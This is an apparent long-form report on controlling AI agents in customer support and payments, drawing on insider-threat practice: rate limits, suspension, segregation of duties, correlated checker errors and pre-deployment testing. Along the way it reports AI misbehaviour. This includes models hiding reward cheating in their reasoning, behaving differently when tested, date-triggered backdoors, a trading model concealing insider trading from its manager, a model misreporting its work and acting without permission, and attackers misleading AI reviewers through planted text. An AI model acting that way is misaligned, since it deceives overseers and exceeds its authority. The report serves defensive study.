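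An agent's written reasoning can be good evidence of what it is about to do. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested small models on pairs of histories in which a file was locked or unlocked and its state then changed. When Qwen3-8B used its own reasoning, it moved the currently unlocked file in 37 pairs and the locked one in 4. When the researchers substituted reasoning written for the opposite version, the model usually followed it even though it was wrong, moving the locked file in 39 pairs and the unlocked one in 4.

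The reasoning is less reliable as an explanation. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents carried out the decisions they stated but could fail to draw the right conclusion from their own reasoning. The measured mismatch between stated and actual decisions also varied about tenfold depending on how the decision was extracted from the text. A deployer can avoid some of this difficulty by having the agent write its decision in a fixed field.

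An agent's written reasoning may also omit something that influenced the result. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. Newer models may do better or worse. Similarly, a support agent could approve a refund because of a manipulative line in an e-mail but mention only the returns policy in its reasoning.

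Training can increase such omissions. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, which describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. The model cheated the scoring more often, and the share of cheating solutions that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The run was not part of any production model. A deployer cannot detect such training from its own logs and would have to ask the developer. An investigator can treat the written reasoning much like a worker's account of an incident and check it against the logged actions and some reruns.

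### Why recording deters an agent less

Unlike the waiters, an agent has no job or income to lose. Unless the deployer gives it a memory, a copy that leaked a record yesterday has no record today of the leak or of anyone's objection to it. Some models behave differently when their input suggests that someone is watching, but a deployer cannot rely on this the way it might rely on an employee's fear of dismissal.

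A deployer that finds a problem in the log can correct every copy of the agent at once, which helps prevent the next loss. The recording can limit the current loss only if it leads to action while the agent is still working.

### Records exposed before anyone acts

A simple formula shows how much time there is:

records exposed = records per hour × hours until stopped

Time can be measured in days instead of hours, as long as both parts use the same unit. A worker who copies 200 records a day, the highest rate alleged at TaskUs, copies 16,000 in 80 working days. An agent that reads one record a second reads 3,600 an hour, or 28,800 in eight hours, and passes the worker's total in less than four and a half hours.

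One record a second is an assumption, and the true rate depends on the system. A single copy of the agent may be slower, because the model has to produce each request and wait for a reply. At one record every ten seconds, one copy would take 2,880 records in eight hours, but ten copies would again take 28,800. The rate can be far higher if the software allows bulk exports, as in the theft a hacker claimed to have carried out at Adobe. A deployer can instead use its own agent's rate, measured from the times in its log.

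Clinton cites a 2026 report by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, which found that organisations took 67 days on average to contain an incident caused by an insider. A person stealing 200 records per working day would take about 9,600 in that time. An agent reading one a second, day and night, would take about 5.8 million, or all of the company's records if there are fewer.

Somebody would have to stop the agent within 200 seconds to limit the loss to 200 records, which is one day's work for the thief. Clinton wants companies to be able to respond in minutes, which would be much faster than 67 days, but at this rate the agent would still expose 600 customers in ten minutes. The deployer therefore needs limits that take effect before anyone reads an alert.

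### Limits that work without a reviewer

A rate limit reduces the number of records an agent can read per hour. If a support agent normally needs no more than 60 an hour, the database can refuse the 61st. Eight hours of misuse would then expose 480 customers instead of 28,800. The limit has to count records rather than requests, because a bulk export can return many records in one request.

Rate limits protect large operations less well. A deployer running 100 copies of an agent may need 6,000 records an hour for legitimate work. If one malicious message misleads every copy, they can expose the records of 48,000 customers in eight hours without exceeding the limit. Such a deployer also needs narrower permissions that limit each copy to the record of the customer whose ticket it is handling.

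A spending cap limits the total loss, however long the problem lasts. Suppose all copies of the agent together may refund $5,000 a day, and only a person can raise that limit. A flaw that nobody notices until the evening can then cost at most $5,000. If the cap is close to the normal daily total, genuine customers will wait for their money on a busy day. An attacker could also use up the allowance on purpose.

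Automatic suspension shortens the time it takes to stop an agent. Software outside the agent monitors the log and disables the agent's access when the agent breaks a rule, for example by trying to open ten records that have no matching ticket. The agent must not be able to change this software or switch it off. The deployer also has to decide how much access to suspend. Cowork's administrators can use one switch to cut the agent's connections to other systems for every user, including in sessions already under way. They can also remove access from one group or block changes in a single system. An automatic rule needs a similar range of options, so that one suspicious ticket does not shut down the whole support desk.

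Suspending an agent can itself cause trouble if it interrupts a task halfway. For example, the agent might have cancelled an order but not yet refunded it. The deployer needs a list of unfinished tasks and somebody to complete them, or customers will discover the problem themselves.

Companies can also make some actions reversible. Railway holds deleted data for 48 hours, and a company could hold large refunds in the same way. The hold has to last longer than it takes somebody to notice the mistake. The car rental firms that lost their bookings at PocketOS noticed quickly, so 48 hours would have been enough, but a wrongly closed account may go unnoticed for months.

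Clinton recommends removing actions such as deleting and sending from an agent's list of tools when the agent doesn't need them. He warns that an agent with access to an engineer's browser or command line may still be able to delete data another way. The hold on such actions therefore belongs in the system that stores the data, where it applies however the request arrives. A hold can't undo a disclosure once a stranger has read a customer's address, so for disclosures the deployer has to rely on narrow permissions, rate limits and quick suspension.

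### AI reviewers and false alarms

Fixed rules catch only what somebody thought to write down, and people cannot read everything else. Suppose agents handle 20,000 tickets a day and make ten tool calls on each. At ten seconds per call, reading the log would take about 69 people working full time. A deployer can have another language model read some of the log.

Such a reviewer works best when given a narrow question. *A False Average* (2026) includes instructions for a reviewer that receives an agent's reasoning, the exact commands it ran and the exact results. The reviewer looks for any action or result that the reasoning claims but the commands and results don't show. This check could catch an agent that falsely reports checking a customer's identity, but it would pass an agent that openly explains a bad refund and then issues it.

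AI reviewers make mistakes even on fairly simple questions. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash read agents' steps and marked those in which the agent had proposed an action and then dropped it. An independent review of 60 marked steps confirmed 40, so a third were false alarms. In most of the false alarms, the agent was only choosing where to begin a search. The question was unrelated to security, and the review covered only marked steps, so it doesn't measure how many the model missed.

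Even a much more accurate reviewer would produce mostly false alarms if misuse is rare. Suppose 10 of the 20,000 daily tickets involve misuse, and the reviewer catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 9 bad tickets and about 200 good ones, so only about 4% of its alarms will be real. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them would take about 35 hours of staff time a day. Staff may also start to close alarms without looking if 24 out of 25 are false.

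An attacker can also mislead the reviewer through the customer messages in the log. For example, the attacker could write that the security team had already approved the refund. The deployer can reduce this risk by showing the reviewer only the tool calls and results, with customers' free text removed, though the reviewer then has less information.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. If each of the 200 false alarms paused one ticket until a person looked at it, 1% of customers would wait longer. If each suspended every copy of the agent, the support desk would hardly operate. A flag from an AI reviewer is enough to pause a ticket. The deployer should suspend every copy only in response to something that almost never happens in legitimate work, such as an attempt to export the whole customer list.

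## Segregation of duties and approval by a second party

Revoking an agent's access limits what it can do next but doesn't recover a large payment it has already sent. Accountants addressed this risk long before computers with segregation of duties, splitting a sensitive transaction so that no single party can complete it. The method depends on the second party noticing what the first got wrong or tried to hide. People can fail at this, and two AI agents are more likely to fail than two people.

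### Three people and one payment

Suppose a client outsources paying its bills, and a garage sends an $8,000 invoice for repairing delivery vans. A clerk at the provider enters the invoice. The software takes the garage's bank details from a list of suppliers that the clerk can't edit. An approver checks the entry against the client's order and a note from the depot that the vans are back, then releases the money. The next morning a reconciler, who can neither enter nor approve payments, compares the bank statement with the client's books.

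If the clerk invents a garage, the approver will find no order for it. If the garage sends its invoice twice and both the clerk and the approver miss it, the reconciler can still spot two identical payments. The reconciler's check is useful because neither colleague can alter the bank's statement.

The software has to enforce the split between entering a payment and approving it, for instance by refusing an approval from the login that made the entry. A clerk who knows the approver's password can still complete the payment alone. An agent can do the same if its permissions, or its permissions combined with another agent's, cover both steps.

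### Barings

Barings, a British merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995 because one man, Nick Leeson, held two of these roles. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) summarises the official British inquiry. Leeson headed the bank's futures subsidiary in Singapore. Barings allowed him to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges by buying on one and selling on the other, which carried little risk. For two and a half years he also made unauthorised bets on Japanese share and bond prices.

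A trading firm normally separates the front office, which makes the trades, from the back office, which records and settles them. Leeson controlled both, so he could change the number and details of his trades in the records, and he hid the losses in secret accounts. At the end of 1994 the hidden losses exceeded £200 million, while the draft accounts showed a profit of £102 million. By February 27, 1995 the losses had reached £827 million, and closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million, more than the whole group's capital of about £350 million.

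An independent back office, with staff who did not answer to Leeson, could have compared the exchanges' statements with the trades he reported and found positions he had no authority to hold. The Reserve Bank of Australia thought that the losses might not have destroyed Barings if the bank had discovered them in December. About a quarter of the total loss came on a single day, so the timing of such a comparison matters a great deal. A monthly reconciliation would be of little use for an AI agent that can make thousands of payments in an afternoon.

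Barings also shows that review by a second party achieves little if nobody acts on the findings. An internal audit in August 1994 pointed to many of the weaknesses in Singapore, but managers acted on it slowly or not at all. They kept sending money to Leeson's subsidiary until it had received twice the group's capital.

### Collusion and shared mistakes

Segregation of duties fails if the parties work together. A clerk and an approver can agree to pay a fictitious garage and divide the money. The reconciler has no reason to object, because the payment on the statement matches an approved entry in the books. Segregation still makes fraud harder, because the clerk has to find a partner and may ask somebody who reports him. A client can make fraud harder still by having its own employee approve what the provider's clerks enter, or by often changing which clerk and approver work together. Customers'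 lawyers allege that team leaders at TaskUs joined in the theft. If so, a review by a team leader would have added no protection.

Approval by a second party can also fail when everyone involved is honest. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pass on about $7.8 million of interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, but sent them about $894 million, mostly its own money. According to the trial court's 2021 decision, two employees of the Indian provider Wipro entered and checked the payment, and a Citibank manager approved it. All three wrongly believed that one setting in the software would keep the loan principal inside the bank, so three checks gave little more protection than one. Some lenders refused to return $504 million. The trial court sided with them, but an appeals court overturned the ruling, as reported in Bloomberg's *Citigroup Wins Appeal in $500 Million Revlon Transfer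 Case* (2022).

### How often two checkers both fail

Suppose each of two checkers misses a faulty payment with probability p. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability p². Their misses may instead have a correlation r, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when the checkers always miss the same payments. For two checkers with the same miss rate, the definition of correlation is

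r = (probability that both miss − p²) / (p(1 − p))

and rearranging it gives

probability that both miss = p² + r·p(1 − p)

With p = 0.05 and r = 0, the result is 0.0025, or 0.25%. With an illustrative r of 0.6, it is 0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.0475 = 0.031, or 3.1%, about twelve times as high. Each checker catches a share (1 − p)(1 − r) of the other's misses, and this share falls steadily as the correlation rises.

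| Correlation between misses | Both miss the fault | Share of one checker's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general version for checkers with different miss rates p₁ and p₂:

p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

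The client can reduce this figure by finding more accurate or less similar checkers. But a less similar checker may also be less accurate, which can raise the figure.

### Evidence that language models share errors

Models from different companies learn from much the same text, so one might expect them to make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a second set, which mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike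 and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes grow more similar as models become more capable.

The 60% describes only cases in which both models failed, so it is not a value of r. Two later papers measured the correlation itself. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images, and found average correlations of 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 between families. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and found an average correlation of 0.39. An r of 0.6 is therefore realistic for some pairs of models, though neither paper tested payment approval.

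Adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli estimates that a panel of k judges has k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes, where r is the correlation between the judges' errors. With nine judges and r = 0.39, that is about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. When they were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never agree on a wrong answer. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Human annotators also made correlated errors, but Kohli's estimate for them was higher, at 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes.

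A majority vote can do worse than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an October 2026 test in which a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but when models got a question wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option.

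With three or more checkers, the correlations between pairs no longer determine how often all of them fail. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) recommends measuring that rate directly. It found that 17 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. For a group of 52 models, the rate was zero on the 130 graduate science questions that all of them had answered. A deployer should therefore test its checkers together, on faults like those it expects in its own payments.

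### Why two copies of one model are a weak pair

Companies can easily use copies of the same model as both clerk and approver, but the copies then share the same training and gaps in knowledge. If the clerk misreads an unusual invoice, the approver will probably misread it too. A hidden instruction in the invoice can mislead both, without the negotiation that two human conspirators need.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how alike such copies are. They asked 15 freely downloadable models to estimate quantities that nobody could look up exactly, and collected 2.5 million answers. Across the questions, the errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.91 if they came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different models. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%,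 because the answers varied mostly around the same wrong value. The 0.91 doesn't transfer directly to the formula, because the models were fairly small, the task had little to do with invoices, and the errors were distances from the true number rather than missed faults. But if misses were that strongly correlated, the second copy would catch less than a tenth of what the first missed.

Letting the copies debate did not help much either. After three rounds, the spread of answers within a team had shrunk by 93%, but the error the copies shared was almost unchanged. Their agreement would make them look more reliable to a manager than they were.

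### Choosing a different checker

Using a model from another company is the simplest improvement, but it may help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge true and false statements, and read the judgements from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. The average correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But both models accepted 8.9% of the false statements in different-family pairs, only slightly less than the 9.8% in same-family pairs. With another way of reading the activity, the share was higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A deployer would do better to test several candidates for accuracy than to pick one because of who made it.

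One of their tests can reveal shared errors even when nobody knows the right answers. The deployer asks both models whether an invoice is for work already done, then whether it is for work not yet done. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error, because one of those answers must be wrong. In the experiments, this test revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It can't detect a shared error when each model's two answers are consistent with each other but wrong.

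The deployer can also give the approver different information. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which a second model decides whether the agent may run a command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this model receives the user's messages and the exact commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve, or the documents the agent has read. The model performed worse in tests when it received them.

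The approving model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary commands and let through 17% of 52 real commands in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For a payment, the equivalent would be to give the approver the invoice amount, the order and the depot's note, but not the clerk's remark that the manager has already agreed.

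Fixed program rules differ most from a language model. No wording in an invoice can change the result of a program that only compares the account number on a payment with the one on the supplier list. The program can still fail because of a bug, as Meta's address check did, or because somebody has put a false supplier on the list. It also doesn't check whether $8,000 is a fair price for the repairs. Rules should handle every decision they cover, leaving only the rest to a language model or a person.

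### People who approve without looking

A human approver has not learned from the same training data as the agent and can phone the garage to check a request. Claude Code usually asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate alone does not prove that users are inattentive, because a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless.

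An experiment that Anthropic paid for gives stronger evidence. A research firm hired 1,053 testers to do programming work with the agent, and replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The model Anthropic uses to approve commands blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

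Anthropic used these results to justify making automatic approval the default in a product it sells. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, so they had nothing of their own to lose. An engineer protecting her company's database would probably be more careful, though she would have to be much more careful to match the model.

A second party has to be reasonably accurate as well as different from the first. The testers and the model were very different checkers. In the published counts, they missed 110 of the same commands, when about 100 would be expected if their misses were unrelated. The correlation was only about 0.09, far lower than in any of the studies of paired models. But the testers caught just 6 commands that the model missed, because they missed 86% of the commands they should have caught.

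Many users avoid the requests. Anthropic found that about half of its active command-line users had written rules letting some commands run without a request, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and users grant the agent more freedom as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A company can forbid users to bypass the requests, but they would then face even more of them, and they already ignore some of the ones they get.

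### Approval for a few important actions

Defenders of human approval can reply that these studies tested it under the worst conditions, because an approver who sees hundreds of routine commands has little reason to read the next one. They can argue that approval works if a company keeps it for a few consequential actions where the approver can tell from the screen what will happen.

Some evidence supports this. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single commands. People clearly read the plans, though many may have rejected them only because they wanted the work done differently, and Anthropic did not test whether they would notice a dangerous plan. Testers caught 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% later, which also suggests that fewer requests would help. But even the early rate is low, so reducing the number of requests is not enough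 if the approver can't easily understand the request or has no stake in the result. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Requiring approval for fewer actions leaves time to check each one properly. Suppose a support desk issues 2,000 refunds a day and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking them all would take 100 hours a day, the work of more than 12 people. If only refunds over $100 need approval, and there are 100 of them, one person can check them in five hours. The limit has to apply to each customer's total, or an agent could issue ten refunds of $90 to one customer without anybody seeing them. A person should also approve any new refund rule before the agent applies it to every customer.

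For each refund, the approver's screen should show the amount, the card, the order and the courier's record. The software should take these facts from the company's own systems, because an agent that has misunderstood the case will also summarise it wrongly. A deployer can occasionally insert a false request, as the research firm did, and count how often its approvers catch it. Without such a test, the deployer can't tell whether a high approval rate reflects good requests or tired approvers.

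### Separating the proposal from the payment

Software can enforce much of this division for agents. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) describes a control program that stands between an agent and the outside services that carry out its requests. The agent can only propose an action, such as paying the garage $8,000. The control program removes any information the payment service doesn't need, checks whether the company's rules allow the payment, and asks for a person's approval where the rules require it. It then chooses an approved service to make the payment and records the result. As with any such gateway, the agent must not be able to get the password for the payment service.

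The division also matters when something breaks. Suppose the control program sends the payment and receives no reply. The service may have failed before paying, or it may have paid but its reply was lost. The two cases look the same from outside. An agent trying to finish its task may treat the silence as a failure and try another payment service, and the garage may then receive $16,000.

Waghmare and Sufi compared four policies for handling 12 kinds of simulated situation, including such faults, with 50 variations of each. One policy retried with another service after every error. It duplicated the effect in all 150 tests where a service had acted but its reply was lost, malformed or incomplete. The control program instead marked the outcome as unknown and never repeated the action at a second service. The tests used scripted requests, artificial services and no language model, so they show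 what happens under each policy but not how often a real agent would retry.

Caution can delay work that a retry would have completed. When the service had failed before acting, retrying elsewhere succeeded in all 50 tests, while the control program completed none of them immediately and left somebody to find out what had happened. Waghmare and Sufi built another version from standard parts that gave the same results as their program on every fault, so a deployer needs the policy more than this particular product. The checks are fast. Processing a small transaction typically took less than half a millisecond.

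The control program can safely repeat a request to the same service if each payment has a unique reference and the service refuses to make two payments with the same reference. When the artificial services did not check references, a repeated request produced a second payment in all 50 tests. The company's software has to assign the reference, because the agent might invent a new one for each attempt, and the service would then treat the second attempt as a different payment.

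The reconciler is still needed. In another set of tests, Waghmare and Sufi shut the control program down partway through a request and restarted it, sometimes without the protections against duplicates. All 60 runs ended with a report of success, but 25 had carried out the action more than once. The duplicates showed up only in a separate record of what the services had done, just as the garage's second $8,000 would show up on the bank statement. The control program would also let through a payment that follows every rule but goes to the wrong supplier. That payment would match the books, so the reconciler would catch the error only by checking the payment against the original invoice.

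## Screening, training and deterrence

Splitting duties, like most of the controls described so far, limits the harm a worker can do, whatever her intentions. Providers also try to hire people who are unlikely to do harm, and to give them reasons to stay honest. These controls on the person run from the first identity check until the worker's account closes. They are hard to apply to an agent because many of them depend on aspects of human life, such as a work history or a fear of prison.

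### From application to exit

A provider hiring for a bank's support desk first checks the applicant's identity and right to work in the country. It then looks for criminal convictions and confirms his education and past jobs, partly to find out whether he lied on the application. For sensitive work it may also ask about large debts, because a person in debt is easier to bribe. New workers learn the client's procedures and start on probation, often with low refund limits and a team leader who reviews more of their calls than usual.

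A worker who breaks the rules may be fired, and one who steals may be arrested, as a former support agent was in the Coinbase case. When a worker leaves, the provider closes their accounts and takes back their badge and laptop.

Background checks cover only a person's past, but most known insiders turned to harm after they had joined, according to Martin and Mercer's *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025). They define an insider as someone who betrays an organisation's trust in potentially harmful ways. A background check has the best chance of catching people who join with hostile plans. These insiders are less common, but thousands of them have still got through.

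### Hired under another name

The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) describes thousands of state-controlled workers who seek remote jobs at Western companies, often under stolen identities. The North Korean government takes an estimated 85% to 90% of the revenue. The schemes raised nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* (DPRK means North Korea).

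The workers get past many of the checks by paying somebody else to take them. An applicant uses a real American's name and forged documents. A stand-in appears on camera for the interview, and others supply fingerprints or a urine sample for a drug test. The employer then posts a laptop to an American address, where a paid host keeps it online, often alongside laptops from other employers. The worker controls it from abroad with remote desktop software or a device attached to its screen and keyboard ports, so the work seems to come from an American home. Some workers pass the job on to cheaper freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or neighbouring countries, so the person doing the work may be neither the applicant nor the person interviewed.

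On October 13, 2026, the US Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, two arrests and the seizure of about 187 devices. Investigators had targeted more than 40 suspected "laptop farms" in Texas. Prosecutors say the two arrested Americans helped North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies, including some in cybersecurity (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*). Cases the department announced in November 2025 involved more than 136 companies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* (Alger, 2026) reported in August that a US federal agency had also hired a North Korean IT worker. These figures cover only the workers investigators found.

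Many of these workers do the job for the wages, but they still endanger the employer's data. The FBI says they almost always take some of it, because most have to record their screens to account for their working day. They record on their own computers, which software on the employer's laptop can't reach.

No single warning sign identifies these workers reliably, so the FBI recommends combining weak signs and verifying identity throughout the job. Signs include remote desktop software on a work laptop and frequent changes of bank account. IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which several governments contributed to, adds that a different person may answer at different times of day. All of these can have innocent explanations. The FBI warns that aggressive filtering can shut out qualified applicants and harm the people whose identities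 the workers stole.

The clients in these cases mostly hired the workers themselves. A BPO client leaves hiring to the provider, so it has even less chance to notice when someone other than the person who passed the check is doing the work.

### The case for borrowing from personnel security

Paul Martin once ran the British government's authority on personnel security, and Sarah Mercer studies AI agents at the Alan Turing Institute. They argue that AI experts and people who manage human insiders rarely think about each other's subject, and that each group could help the other. Their definition of an insider applies to a machine if "entity" replaces "person".

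Martin and Mercer divide protective measures into those an organisation applies before it trusts somebody, those it applies afterwards, and foundations such as governance. The later measures carry over to AI with little change, since a company can limit, monitor and investigate an agent much as it does a worker. The earlier ones need substitutes. A model has no school record, but its developer may publish a model card, a document on its purpose and test results that serves as a CV. Its training data takes the place of a person's associates. They also imagine a public body keeping a register of wrongdoing by AI systems, which would serve as a criminal record.

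They admit that many personnel security practices have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence", and they call the evidence on both human and AI insiders flimsy. Even the personality traits that research links to insider behaviour, such as narcissism, raise the risk only slightly. A deployer that copied a vetting procedure step by step might therefore copy something that never worked on people. The stages of employment are still useful as a checklist, because they show where an agent may not be subject to any controls.

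| Control on a person | Nearest control on an agent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Confirming the model version, instructions and tools | The supplier may change the model afterwards |
| Background check | Testing before release | The tester can repeat it thousands of times |
| Training | The developer's training and the deployer's instructions | Good behaviour may not carry over to new tasks |
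| Probation | A trial with few permissions and close monitoring | The result applies to every copy of that version |
| Supervision | Logs, rate limits and automatic suspension | Software has to act before a supervisor could |
| Dismissal and prosecution | Suspension or withdrawal | The agent may have no reason to fear it |
| Closing accounts on exit | Revoking credentials, clearing memory, stopping copies | Many copies may be running at once |

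### Tests in place of a background check

A deployer can watch an agent face nearly the same temptation a thousand times, which an employer cannot do with an applicant. For example, the deployer can build a copy of its support system with invented customers, leave a password in a file the agent will open, and submit a ticket that the agent could close faster by using the password. It can then reset everything and repeat the test with different wording. Martin and Mercer suggest that a well-equipped tester might evaluate a language model in a day, far less time than it takes to form a reliable view of a person.

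Suppose an agent misbehaves on a fraction p of tickets, and the tests are independent and resemble real work. The chance that it passes all of n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate of misbehaviour that a perfect record leaves reasonably plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n randomly chosen checks find no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n for large n. A team leader who reviews five tickets a month during a three-month probation sees 15. If all 15 are clean, the worker could still be mishandling up to 18% of her tickets. For an agent with 3,000 clean tests, the limit falls to 0.1%.

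At a desk that handles 20,000 tickets a day, 0.1% is still 20 tickets. Lowering the limit to one a day would take about 60,000 clean tests. Those tests would use a lot of computing, but the result covers every copy of the agent, whereas a provider has to assess each worker separately.

### A model that failed its screening

Developers run their own tests on a model before a deployer receives it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation process", which a model must pass before the company's own staff can use it. (Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want from it.) OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the protections for release to customers and also a stage of use inside the company, similar to probation for a new employee, with alignment tests and close monitoring.

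On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its next model, planned for October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe (Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

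Both faults would matter at a support desk. An agent with the first fault might report that it had verified a caller when it hadn't. The second resembles the PocketOS agent's use of a token nobody had given it.

Zeff reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. A deployer that chose its agent on skill alone would have preferred it. OpenAI gave up this more capable product because of the tests, and that is good evidence that this kind of screening can stop a release. But OpenAI was judging its own model by its own standard, and a deployer whose agent handles bank accounts may need a stricter one.

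### Behaviour outside the test

Job applicants behave well at interviews because they know somebody is judging them. Some models also behave differently when their input looks like a test. Suppose an agent would misuse 1% of real tickets, but recognises nine out of ten tests and handles those correctly. It would fail about 3 of 3,000 tests (0.1%) instead of 30. At 20,000 tickets a day, the deployer would expect 20 to be misused, when the actual number would be about 200.

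A test can also miss behaviour that depends on a condition the test does not include. Martin and Mercer cite experiments in which researchers trained models to begin acting harmfully on a certain date. Later safety training did not fully remove this deceptive behaviour. A deployer that tested such a model a month before the date might find nothing wrong.

Deployers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from old tickets with customers' details replaced. Martin and Mercer recommend keeping evaluations private so that nobody can prepare a model for them. Deployers can also compare test results with their logs of live tickets. If an agent opens unrelated accounts in 1% of live tickets but almost never in tests, the tests are not measuring its normal behaviour.

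### Training that carries over, and training that does not

A good record on one task may be weak evidence of how a model or a person will behave on the next. Developers use alignment training to make a model behave well in general, including in situations they did not foresee. Two publications from Anthropic in 2026 suggest that this sometimes works.

*Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues, from May, is the more encouraging paper. In experiments on older Claude models, training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents that explain how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well.

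Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model directly on cases like those in the test. This improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits. Similarly, a call-centre trainee who memorises the answers to a fraud quiz might still give a password to a caller whose story was not in it. A developer that trains on its own screening test can therefore make the test useless without making the model safer.

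In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was more pessimistic. *Interpretability team priorities update* says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings can be true, because some training methods can carry over well while many do not, but a deployer usually cannot tell which kind of training its model received.

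It is safer to screen an agent separately for each job. If a company moves its refund agent to account recovery, the agent should start there with few permissions and close monitoring, even if it made no mistakes with refunds. Martin and Mercer warn that people may trust a model too much when it is nearly always right, and then miss the one damaging falsehood.

### An update as a change of worker

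If a North Korean worker passes the job to a freelancer, the employer ends up with somebody it never screened. A model update can put a deployer in much the same position, because the agent keeps its name, login and permissions while a different model chooses its actions.

Martin and Mercer note that a system may get less scrutiny when it is updated than it did before it was first deployed. Suppliers can also change part of a hosted service without the user knowing. Anthropic, by contrast, knew about the model change that came before its incident-response agent unexpectedly requested a code fix.

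The deployer's own staff can alter an agent too. Martin and Mercer use the term "prompt-rot" for the effect of well-meaning edits to an agent's instructions over time. Each edit may be sensible, but nobody has tested the result as a whole.

A deployer can reduce these risks by asking the developer for a version of the model that won't change and recording which version handled each ticket. After any change to the model, the instructions or the tools, the deployer can rerun all its tests and put the new version on probation. At a desk with 20,000 tickets a day, a new version given 1% of the work would handle 3,000 live tickets in 15 days, while the old version handled the rest.

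### Deterrence

The threat of dismissal or prison gives people a reason to follow rules even when they disagree with them. Martin and Mercer describe an experiment in which a language model acting as a stock trader received an inside tip. The model's instructions made clear that management disapproved of insider trading, but it traded on the tip anyway and hid the reason from its manager. Martin and Mercer comment that most people would infer that they had better obey if they wanted to keep the job, but that this is not obvious to a language model.

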